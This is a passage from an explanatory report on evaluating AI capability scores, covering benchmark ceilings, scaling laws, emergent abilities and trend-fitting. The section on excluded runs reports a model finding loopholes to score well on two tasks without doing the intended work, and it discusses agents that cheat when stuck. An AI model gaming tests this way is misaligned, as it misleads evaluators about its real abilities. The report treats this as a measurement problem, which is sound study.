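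The choice of ceiling can greatly change a residual. If a model scores 52% on ExploitGym and the baseline is 39%, the gap is 13 points. Dividing both scores by a ceiling of 65% gives 80% and 60%, a gap of 20 points. On the logistic scale used for capability indexes (with α at 1), the gap grows from 0.53 units to 0.98. It would be 0.83 with a ceiling of 70% and 1.25 with a ceiling of 60%.

Epoch AI therefore checked other values, and its conclusions about the models' overall cyber ability were the same for any ExploitGym ceiling of 50% or more. The overall estimate combines about fifteen benchmarks, so one uncertain ceiling affects it less than it would affect a single benchmark's score. Epoch AI is less confident about CyberGym and suspects its real ceiling is below 95%. The instructions don't make clear that the model must use the described weakness, and leading models cause a crash at least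 95% of the time if crashes from any weakness count. Some of their failures may therefore come from misunderstanding the instructions.

### Runs excluded for cheating

A high score can also come from cheating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview says that Anthropic automatically checked every transcript from its AI research tasks for failed tools, faulty test environments, refusals and cheating. In two tasks, the model found new ways to score well without doing the intended work. Anthropic excluded all flagged runs from the final scores, and people reviewed every run with the maximum score. This human review matters most when the published result is the best of several runs, because one undetected cheat would then determine the result.

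Excluding runs in which the agent cheated gives a different success rate from counting them as failures. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts, cheats in three, and succeeds honestly in five of the other seven. Its success rate is 80% if the cheating counts as success, 71% if the evaluator excludes those runs, and 50% if they count as failures. Excluding them is reasonable if the agent cheats regardless of difficulty. But if it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs are the easier ones, and 71% is too high. Closing the loophole and running the task again is better than excluding the runs or counting them as failures, though the agent may find another loophole.

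The models used to set the baseline need the same inspection. Anthropic found that a bug had limited models that accept a million input tokens to 200,000. It retested the older Claude Opus 4.6 and updated that model's scores. If the limit had lowered the older model's scores, part of the newer model's apparent improvement would have come from the bug. Anthropic reports that the corrections did not change its earlier conclusions.

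### Inspecting only surprising results

Evaluators tend to look for mistakes when a result surprises them. Suppose twenty models all have a true residual of zero, but benchmark errors raise ten of the scores by 4 points and lower the other ten by 4. An evaluator who investigates only the disappointing scores will correct those ten and leave the others. The average residual is then +2, even though every correction was right. Investigating only impressive scores would produce an average of −2.

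The same problem arises within one model's answers. In the four audits that covered 250 rejected answers, Ansari and colleagues did not review the 252 answers that the original graders had accepted. If 5% of those were wrong, the audits missed about 13 errors, roughly as many as the 12 model errors they found. If reviewers had checked a random sample of 60 accepted answers and found no mistakes, they could have been about 95% confident that the error rate was below 5%. The audits of the other two benchmarks, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, avoided this problem because experts reviewed every selected question, whether or not the model had passed it.

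One-sided inspection also affects which questions remain. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written academic questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the researchers removed 86 faulty questions. The increase came entirely from having fewer questions, since the model's average number of accepted answers fell slightly, from about 96 out of 202 to 91 out of 116. GPT-5.6-Sol had failed all 86 removed questions in the run used for the audit, so any faulty question it had passed in that run stayed in.

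Ansari and colleagues note that the model had often solved the excluded questions and was marked wrong only because the reference answer was wrong, so the exclusions didn't simply remove questions it couldn't solve. But a comparison between models may still favour the one whose failures decided the exclusions. GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from 6 points to 14 after the exclusions. Most of that growth comes from dividing by fewer questions, and the rest could come from the selection or from chance differences between runs.

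An evaluator can reduce these biases by choosing answers at random from both successes and failures, for the tested model and for the models used to set the baseline. Reviewers should not know which model wrote an answer or whether its score was unexpected.

### Comparing transcripts from saturated benchmarks

When nearly all of a model's answers are correct, how it reached them may still reveal something about its ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this with past models. For each half-year, the researchers used seven or eight models from the previous half-year as references and tried to predict the ability of eight newer ones. They treated a question as saturated if the three best reference models had all answered it correctly. The prediction methods used only transcripts of correct answers to saturated questions. The researchers then compared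 the predictions with the newer models' measured ability on the remaining, harder questions.

The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model compares two transcripts for evidence of which model is more capable. The researchers used the reference models' known abilities to convert these comparisons into predictions. Across 16 newer models, the predictions had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. Scoring each transcript separately gave an error of 1.01, and measuring features such as length gave 0.86.

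| Field | Baseline error | Error with pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |

Only the improvements in coding and cybersecurity were statistically significant. The baseline was also easy to beat because it assigned every new model the average ability of the reference models, and new models are usually better than old ones. A baseline that allowed for half a year of ordinary progress would probably have made the improvements smaller, so the results don't show how much the transcripts improve predictions beyond a simple trend.

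The useful information was often in the models' reasoning. Hiding the reasoning raised the error from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding and from 0.20 to 0.75 in cybersecurity. Developers of closed models usually keep the reasoning secret, but the method still beat the baseline for all six closed models tested on coding.

Pairwise judging failed for the models that had changed most. In mathematics, it underestimated the five reasoning models from early 2025 by 2.1 to 3.0 units of ability. The mean squared error for these models was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for three models of the older kind from the same period. Hiding the reasoning text lowered the error to 3.37, which was still high. An evaluator who used this method to check a saturated score could therefore miss much of a real jump in ability, especially if the jump came from a new way of solving problems.

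### Why a label does not prove a cause

After reading a failed run, an evaluator might label it "bad planning" or "forgot the goal". Other readers may agree on the label even if it is not the reason the run failed. Peng and colleagues describe a study of more than 3,100 agent runs in which an AI judge sorted failures into seven categories. The judge agreed well with a human reader on a pilot sample of 40 runs (κ = 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). This agreement is evidence that the labels are reproducible, but the judge and the human both knew that the run had failed, and neither could see what would have happened without the supposed mistake.

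It can also be hard to agree on what caused a failure. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 29 failed runs of systems made up of several cooperating agents. Earlier annotators had marked one step in each run as the cause of the failure, but Ma and colleagues considered 14 of these labels uncertain. In nine of those 14 cases, the system had made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes. In five, more than one agent was responsible, and in seven, the marked step contained no clear error (some cases had more than one of these problems). GPT-5 picked the marked step in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones.

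Ma and colleagues therefore treat a label as a hypothesis and test it. Their system changes the suspected instruction or plan, keeps everything that happened before it, and runs the agents again from that point. If the agents carry out the change and still fail, the explanation was probably wrong or incomplete. On two sets of tasks, these changes turned 18% and 28% of failed attempts into successes. The tests confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the proposed explanations and left the rest undecided.

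A success after the change is limited evidence that the change fixed the failure, because agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt anyway. An evaluator should also repeat the run without the change and compare the success rates. Ma and colleagues also found that different changes could each repair the same failure, so a successful repair doesn't identify a single cause.

### Supplying or corrupting a prerequisite

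A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability the task is meant to test, or because it made a mistake in an earlier step. Supplying correct answers to the earlier steps can help separate these explanations, as the clean checkpoints do for the horizon residual. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (Hu, Potetz and colleagues, 2026) introduces CADET, a benchmark for models that work with images and text. It divides 10 tasks into 46 smaller ones and records how they depend on each other. The researchers tested 12 models on the dependent tasks in three ways: with no help, with correct answers to the prerequisites, and with wrong answers to them.

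| Type of task | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with correct prerequisites | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 59% | 80% | about half |
| Spatial | 56% | 67% | 25% |
| Temporal | 46% | 61% | 28% |
| Cognitive | 41% | 72% | 54% |

Without help, the models did worst on cognitive tasks. When given correct prerequisites, they did better on these than on spatial and temporal tasks, so many of the original cognitive errors probably began in earlier steps, though an evaluator might attribute them to weak reasoning. Most errors on spatial and temporal tasks remained, which suggests a weakness in those abilities.

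One prerequisite usually mattered far more than the others. Supplying only the most useful one gave 84% of the improvement from supplying all of them. The most useful prerequisite was rarely the one with the lowest accuracy. In tasks with many prerequisites, it gave 76% of the full improvement, while the one that models most often got wrong gave only 36%. An evaluator who blamed the failure on the weakest step would often choose the wrong one.

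The wrong answers lowered accuracy for all 12 models on perception and spatial tasks, but raised it for 10 of the 12 on cognitive tasks. In tasks that required a long series of actions, wrong answers eventually helped about as much as correct ones. Even a wrong answer shows the model which intermediate question to consider, which may help it organise the problem. Some of the 54% improvement on cognitive tasks could therefore come from that guidance rather than from correcting earlier mistakes.

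Comparing correct answers with wrong ones doesn't fully isolate the effect of correctness either. Hu and colleagues often marked correct locations and paths on the image as well as describing them, but they supplied wrong answers only as text. A fairer test of the guidance effect would include the intermediate question without its answer, and would present correct and wrong answers in the same form.

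## Predicting a score from compute and from other benchmarks

After checking the observed score, evaluators still need a baseline to compare it with. A controlled rerun can supply one, but outsiders often have only a model's published scores and a rough estimate of its training compute. One statistical method predicts the score from training compute, based on how earlier models improved as they grew. Another predicts it from the same model's scores on other benchmarks. A model can beat one prediction but only match the other.

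### From compute to training loss

In the main phase of training (pretraining), a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss measures how badly it does this, so lower is better. Loss falls smoothly as models grow, and researchers call the equations that describe the fall scaling laws. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the most common form:

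L = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

L is the loss, p is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and d is the amount of training data. ε is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. Researchers estimate ε and the other constants from models they have already trained. Training compute c is about 6pd operations, and if the developer splits it between parameters and data in the best way, then

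L − ε ∝ c^(−ικ/(ι+κ))

If ι and κ are both 0.3, the exponent is −0.15, and ten times as much compute removes 29% of the reducible part of the loss. A loss of 2.0, of which 1.7 is irreducible, would fall to 1.91.

The forecast depends on ε, which nobody can observe. Suppose a second curve has an ε of 1.5 and an exponent of −0.09. Both curves give the current model a loss of 2.0 and have the same slope there, so data from similar models can barely distinguish them. Their predictions differ by only 0.006 with ten times the compute, but by 0.04 with a thousand times (1.81 and 1.77). When Lourie and colleagues fitted separate curves to independent samples of small models, the curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of ε varied widely. In a comparison of two ways to arrange a model's layers, the predicted winner at very large scale depended on whether the researchers assumed that both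 had the same ε.

Badly tuned small models can also bias the baseline. Small models are more sensitive than large ones to settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. In one study, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best achievable loss for models with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With only four settings for each size, the study found no visible scaling law, and it needed 256 to get an accurate one. When models are poorly tuned, the smallest tend to have the most excess loss. A curve fitted to such models then falls too steeply and predicts too low a loss for the next large model, which may seem to underperform.

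### From training loss to a task score

The evaluator then has to convert the predicted loss into a benchmark score. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, give a typical formula:

y = a × exp(cx) + b

Here y is the score, x measures how badly the model predicts a sample of text held back from training, and a, b and c are constants (c is no longer compute). If a = 4, c = −1 and b = 0, the two losses of 1.81 and 1.77 predict scores of about 66% and 68%. The uncertainty about ε makes the baseline uncertain by more than 2 points, before counting any error in this second formula.

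The second formula often fails. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, were widely scattered, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

Even the direction of a comparison can depend on the text used to measure loss. The earlier study trained some models on a collection of web pages called C4 and others on a different collection called RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models did better than the C4 models at a given loss on C4, but worse at a given loss on computer code. If one group served as the baseline for the other, the residual would change sign with the choice of text.

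Test details also affect the trend. Two studies shared ten tasks but found clearly different trends on three of them. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. On BoolQ, one study found no trend, probably because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

These failures are partly due to changes in the training data. The 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues cites evidence that models with the same loss and pretraining data have the same abilities, even if their sizes and architectures differ. The method should therefore work best within a family of models trained on the same data, but evaluators usually want to compare a new model with predecessors or competitors trained on different data. Forecasts based on pretraining loss also miss anything the developer adds after pretraining. Much of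 what set o1 apart came from later training, so such a forecast would have left it in the residual.

### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scores

Some abilities seem to appear so suddenly that no extrapolation from smaller models could have predicted them. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³.

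Another example is Word in Context, a test of understanding word meanings. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given one example, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. Google's PaLM later succeeded with about eight times as much compute and no major change in design. A baseline extrapolated from GPT-3 would have predicted a score no better than guessing, so PaLM's entire improvement would have been a residual.

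Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued in 2023 that the scoring rule usually creates the jump. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, the power formula for an agent's steps applies here too:

accuracy ≈ p^L

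The table shows four models that answer questions requiring ten tokens.

| Accuracy per token | Answers with all ten tokens right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 2 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 1 |

Accuracy per token rises by 10 points from each model to the next. An evaluator who saw only the middle column and extended its last increase would predict 18.7% for the fourth model and find a residual of 16 points. Using accuracy per token instead, the evaluator would have predicted 34.9% and found no residual. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. On 100 questions, the first model has a 55% chance of getting every one wrong and appearing to have no ability.

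Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also examined the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when Schaeffer's team scored the probabilities it assigned to the options.

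Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors aren't independent, so p^L can be too low or too high. Suppose each answer is ten tokens long, and a model gets every token right on half the questions and 80% right on the rest. Its average accuracy per token is 90%, but it answers 55% of the questions perfectly instead of the 35% that p^L predicts. Errors can also make later errors more likely. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), models repeated a simple operation many times, and beyond a certain length their accuracy dropped much faster than a constant error rate would predict. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) also rejects the power formula because errors in successive tokens are correlated. The product baseline for agents doesn't require independent errors.

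### Jumps that remain under other scoring rules

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell as models grew, while the scores were still near chance. But they couldn't tell from this at what size the scores would jump. They also pointed out that many emergent tasks require only a single choice, so errors can't accumulate over a long answer. Multiple-choice scoring has its own threshold, however, since a question's score changes from 0 to 1 when the correct option becomes the most probable.

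Counting wrong tokens isn't neutral either. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, reports the objection that this measure ignores the size of an arithmetic error. If the correct sum is 5,000, the answers 5,001 and 9,000 each have one wrong digit.

Jumps under continuous measures are more direct evidence against the scoring explanation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares three methods of scoring the multiple-choice tests MMLU and C-Eval. Two of the methods use the probabilities the model assigns to the options, so they can register small improvements. Under all three, performance began to rise only after pretraining loss fell below a certain value. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in continuous measures in much smaller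 models.

The MMLU result is hard to interpret because a model must learn the multiple-choice format before its knowledge can affect its score. A model that doesn't understand what the letters stand for assigns the correct letter roughly chance probability, however much it knows. A continuous score can't remove that threshold. The equal-practice experiments described earlier support this explanation, because practice made abilities appear in much smaller models.

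The jumps might also reflect a general ability to learn from examples. Wei and colleagues measured many emergent abilities by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. If models become much better at using such examples at a certain size, their scores could jump on many unrelated tasks without any separate improvement in arithmetic or vocabulary. An evaluator could repeat the tests without examples, but smaller models might then fail because they don't understand the instructions. In one experiment that Wei and colleagues describe, training to follow instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks, and improved performance only at around 100 billion parameters.

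The scoring explanation therefore accounts for many of the original examples, especially those with long answers, but probably not all of them. It also doesn't make the abilities less useful or dangerous. Someone who needs a correct sum gains little from a model that gets most of the digits right. Evaluators should record a finer measure alongside the final score, because it may reveal progress that a baseline built from final scores would miss.

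### Differences between training runs

A jump can also come from luck in training. A number called the seed determines the model's random starting parameters and the random order of its training data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models with hundreds of different seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of models that had learned to handle longer numbers and one of models that had not. Larger models were more likely to succeed.

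Suppose 30% of training runs at one size produce a model that scores 60%, and the other 70% produce one that scores 10%. The average is 25%, but no model scores near it. Against a baseline of 25%, the residual is either +35 or −15 points. If those proportions are reversed at the next size, the average rises to 45%, while the most common score jumps from 10% to 60%. An evaluator who saw one typical model of each size would conclude that the ability appeared suddenly.

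Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in their addition experiments. The most common score jumped at a certain model size, while the average rose more gradually. There was also a real threshold earlier, at three layers. Models with fewer layers never learned to add longer numbers, and the two clusters appeared abruptly once a third layer made this possible. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous, loss-based measure, so the scoring rule alone did not create them.

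To test larger models without training them from scratch, the researchers used Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba. They replaced the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer with random values, then trained 80 copies on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most copies of the half-billion-parameter version scored near zero because they failed to give answers in the right format. With 10% MMLU data, some copies still scored near zero, while others scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. With more than 20% MMLU data, every copy scored around 25% or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter version reached that level consistently with only 10% MMLU data.

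These experiments show that the same training recipe can produce very different scores near the model size where an ability becomes learnable. They don't show how often this happens in leading models, which are far larger and rarely trained twice. The second experiment also mostly concerned the multiple-choice format. Still, the usual standard error for a test covers only the choice of questions, and retesting the same model can't show whether another training run would have scored differently.

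### Algorithmic progress as what compute doesn't explain

A compute baseline also yields estimates of algorithmic progress, since newer models tend to beat older ones trained with the same compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculate this residual for METR's time horizons. In their model,

log Y = α + γ log A + γ log C

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. Nobody can measure A directly, but models trained with the same algorithms and different amounts of compute reveal γ, the effect of compute alone. The growth of A then follows from the growth of the other two:

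growth of log A = (growth of log Y)/γ − growth of log C

For example, suppose time horizons double every seven months (a factor of 3.3 a year) and training compute grows fourfold a year. If γ is 0.45, algorithms must have improved by a factor of 3.5 a year to account for the rest. If γ is 0.6, the factor is 1.8, and if γ is 0.4, it is 4.9. A modest error in the effect of compute therefore causes a large error in the estimate of algorithmic progress.

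Whitfill and colleagues estimated γ from two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A single slope fitted both reasonably well (R² = 0.91), and the fit improved to 0.95 after they allowed for models with an inefficient balance of parameters and data. They estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5 times a year. But they measured Llama's time horizons less carefully than METR usually does and inferred Qwen's from benchmarks, and the line seemed to level off for the largest models. The progress estimate also counts anything else that improved between generations as better algorithms, which could include better data, more practice on the type of test or more leaked questions.

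*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the study that found larger gains at larger scales, tried to explain this residual with experiments. An earlier estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and others (2024) implied that algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Experiments that removed individual innovations from small models accounted for less than a factor of 10, and adding other innovations from the literature brought the total to less than 100. Experiments that compared how older and newer architectures improved with scale accounted for a factor of 6,930. Most of that gain came from the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, whose advantage grows with compute.

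The experiments account for a 6,930-fold gain out of 22,000. That is about 32% by simple division but 88% on a logarithmic scale, which is the fairer comparison because efficiency gains multiply. A factor of about 3.2 remains unexplained. The researchers could explain less than half of the gain when they assumed that an innovation helps equally at every model size. The 88% relies on extrapolating small experiments to much larger models, so it isn't a direct measurement.

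Algorithmic progress may itself depend on compute, because researchers need compute to test new ideas. Whitfill and colleagues assume that

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute spent on experiments and β and λ are positive constants. A positive β means that each further percentage gain is harder to achieve. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If companies increase their training and experimental compute at the same rate, then growth in compute determines the entire growth in time horizons, including the part that the first calculation attributed to algorithms.

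If compute growth slows after about 2028, as OpenAI projects, the model predicts a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. A baseline that used only dates would make AI models on this slower path look like failures. But the model assumes that compute limits research and that adding researchers, human or AI, doesn't change the pace. If AI systems could speed up research without more experimental compute, time horizons would grow faster than the model predicts. Past data can't show whether these assumptions are right, because compute, staff and algorithms all grew together.

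### Predicting a score from a model's other scores

An evaluator who doesn't know a model's compute can look at its results on other tests instead. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes a version that Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto introduced in 2024 as observational scaling laws. They collected the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that capture the most variation. Three combinations captured 96.7% of it, and the first alone captured about 80%. Each model's three values, s₁, s₂ and s₃, then serve as measures of its capabilities and predict its score on another task:

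score ≈ σ(β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + β₃s₃ + α)

As in the capability index, σ is the logistic function. Within a family of models, each capability rises with the logarithm of compute:

s = t × log c + v

The constants t and v differ between families, so one developer can get more capability from the same compute than another. Ruan and colleagues fitted the equations to weaker models and predicted the scores of stronger ones, including on some tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. Their predictions were more accurate than predictions based on compute or parameter counts.

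The single-number index by Ho and colleagues can be used in the same way. Its predictions explain on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. Part of the remaining variation comes from the differences between developers noted earlier, such as Claude models' strength at coding and weakness with images. Epoch AI titled its analysis of this pattern *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. An evaluator can add a second number for the pattern, which may make a Claude model's high coding score unsurprising. But the second number doesn't show whether the pattern comes from training data, practice or something else.

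Principal component analysis also has no separate term for errors that affect only one benchmark, such as those caused by a confusing instruction. If a model loses points on one test because of the answer format, the model's estimated capabilities fall slightly, which changes the predictions for every other test.

### Separating model size from ability

Kearns's structured capabilities model tries to correct this by giving each benchmark its own error term. It also lets a model's capabilities depend on its number of parameters, n:

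capability = w × log n + model-specific error

transformed score = weighted sum of capabilities + benchmark-specific error

The transformation allows for random guessing and for the S-shaped relation between ability and scores. Kearns fitted the five-capability version to the scores of 4,395 public models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult subset of BIG-Bench.

Size alone was an unreliable baseline. It explained 52% of the variation in scores on a task that asks for humorous changes to names, but only 12% on a puzzle about who is lying. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64 before Kearns adjusted for size and 0.48 afterwards, so a model that did better than its size predicted on one task tended to do so on others.

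The remaining correlation must come from something the models share beyond their number of parameters. Training data is a likely source, because two models of the same size can be trained on very different amounts of data, and so with very different amounts of compute. Practice on this type of question is another. The 4,395 models also use only 64 architectures, so many are probably closely related and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

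Kearns then held back one task at a time and predicted its scores from those on the other 18. Kearns fitted the equations to the 80% of models that scored lowest on the held-back task and tested them on the top 20%. The table gives the mean squared error on the transformed scale, averaged over all 19 tasks.

| Prediction from | Weaker 80% of models | Best 20% of models |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 1.70 | 3.56 |
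| Observational scaling laws | 0.91 | 1.47 |
| Structured capabilities model | 0.86 | 1.16 |

Scores on other tasks predicted the score on the held-back task far better than model size did. But every method was less accurate for the best models, whose residuals evaluators most want to interpret. An evaluator who estimated the uncertainty from weaker models would therefore underestimate it for the best ones.

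The structured model's advantage over observational scaling laws wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of the difference between their average errors on the best models came from one task, which involved working out when events happened. The structured model had a lower error on 12 of the 19 tasks, so the result is at most weak evidence that it makes better predictions.

Kearns also argues that the general ability found in earlier studies is mostly a stand-in for size. An ordinary factor model, which leaves size out, attributed 72% of the variation that tasks shared to a single factor. The largest factor in the structured model, which uses transformed scores, accounted for only 41%. But most of this drop came from the transformation, since an ordinary factor model fitted to the transformed scores also attributed 41% to its largest factor. Size explained less than half the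 variation in the original dominant factor (R² = 0.47), and the correlations that remained after adjusting for size suggest that some models have higher general ability for other reasons. An evaluator who treated general ability as only size would miss these differences.

### Hidden compute and overlapping benchmarks

The two kinds of baseline can show different amounts of unexplained performance. Suppose a model scores 70% on a coding test, where its estimated compute predicts 60% and its other scores predict 68%. The residual is 10 points against the first baseline and 2 against the second, so the model probably scores higher than its estimated compute predicts on most tests. Its developer may have found better training methods or used more compute than the evaluator assumed. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 5 points, as in the earlier example, extra compute would explain all 10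 points only if the evaluator had underestimated it a hundredfold.

If the predictions were reversed, with 68% from compute and 60% from other scores, the model would be unusually good at coding compared with its other abilities. Leaked coding questions, extra training on coding or a new coding skill could explain this, but an error in the compute estimate could not.

When a company keeps its compute secret, only the comparison with the score predicted from other benchmarks is reliable, and it can miss even a very large improvement. If a new training method raises a model's scores on every benchmark, the predictions from those benchmarks rise too, and the residual may stay near zero. Observational scaling laws don't solve this, because the evaluator still has to know the compute to find out whether a new model family gets more capability from it than other families do.

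The second baseline also fails when it includes the ability the evaluator wants to study. Suppose an index is the average of four benchmarks, one of which is the coding test, and a new skill adds 8 points to that test alone. The index rises by 2 points, so if the evaluator uses it to predict the coding score, the residual is 6 points instead of 8. If three of the four benchmarks test coding and the skill adds 8 points to each, the index rises by 6 and the residual shrinks to 2, so the evaluator would mistake most of the new ability for general progress.

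An evaluator can solve the first problem by removing the target benchmark from the index, as Kearns did with each task. Solving the second requires removing every benchmark that depends on the same skill, and the evaluator may not know which ones do. Each removal also makes the prediction less precise. Ho and colleagues included only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. If a model had exactly four scores and three came from coding tests, removing those three would leave a baseline based on one score.

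New benchmarks can create the opposite error. Ho and colleagues suspect that their index overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models have done well on them yet. If so, the predicted scores for stronger models are too low, and the first model to do well on such a test may have a large positive residual mainly because nobody knew how hard the test was.

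## Measuring how far a new model stands from the trend

Developers often keep a model's training compute secret, but its release date is public, so evaluators can nearly always compare its score with the trend over time. The date is only a proxy for what developers change, so a gap from the trend includes the effect of everything that changed faster or slower than usual. A model could be five months ahead of the trend because its developer found a new training method, spent more than usual on compute, or announced the model earlier in development than usual.

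Ordinary causes can produce a large gap. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in METR's time horizons and compute for the other 54%. If one developer's compute grew twice as fast as usual for a year while its algorithms improved at the normal pace, its time horizon would end the year about 6.5 months ahead of the trend (54% of twelve months).

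Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR's method doesn't use release dates to estimate time horizons, so the exponential growth in METR's chart is a result, not an assumption. They also estimated how hard METR's 228 tasks are for AI models, and found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models in the easier range seemed to progress quickly, and an evaluator who extrapolated that pace would set the baseline too high for later models.

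### The shape of the trend

The baseline also depends on which curve the evaluator extends. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures of capability. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that allows five attempts and no outside tools. The simplest curve was a straight line. Another fitted separate lines to reasoning models and to all other models, and a third could bend once. The other five accelerated, and the most extreme was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date.

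A flexible curve can fit past scores closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on results it had left out of the fit (cross-validation). For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions were from the scores of later models. It then added one more model to the fit and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months.

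On three of the four measures, Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up rather than followed a single line from 2023 onward. The pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, predicted best across these three. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The conclusion was the same for four ways of selecting the data, including one that kept frequent releases from looking like fast progress. But several of the accelerating curves also predicted well, so the study doesn't establish a precise growth rate.

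These differences grow quickly when an evaluator extends the curves. Epoch AI's two lines were less than 7 points apart when o1 came out. By April 2026, the line for non-reasoning models would have reached about 142 and the line for reasoning models about 159. A model that scored 160 that month would be three years ahead of the non-reasoning line and about a month ahead of the reasoning line.

Cross-validation doesn't fully protect against hindsight. Analysts separated reasoning models from the rest after seeing how well they did, and nobody would have had a reason to draw a separate trend line for them in early 2024. The next important change in training could make the current trend lines obsolete in the same way.

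The acceleration may also be limited to certain skills. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. However, it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a change reliably. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reward the model for correct ones. An evaluator who applied the faster trend to skills that are harder to check could mistake ordinary progress for a hidden failure.

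### An S-shaped alternative

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from METR's data. They fitted an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, the latest from November 2025. Growth on such a curve speeds up until an inflection point and then slows. METR had also fitted a sigmoid, with an inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues' fit put the inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

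Ge and colleagues' sigmoid fitted the data with a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they had chosen the sigmoid to minimise this error, while METR had minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. The choice matters because time horizons vary so much. Suppose a curve predicts 120 minutes for a model with a horizon of 150, and 2 minutes for a model with a horizon of 4. On the ordinary scale, the first squared error is 225 times as large as the second, so the newest models, which have the longest horizons, almost entirely determine the fit. On the logarithmic scale, the second error is larger. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and that they tested each curve on the same data they had used to fit it.

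They also proposed an explanation for why growth could look exponential and then stop:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

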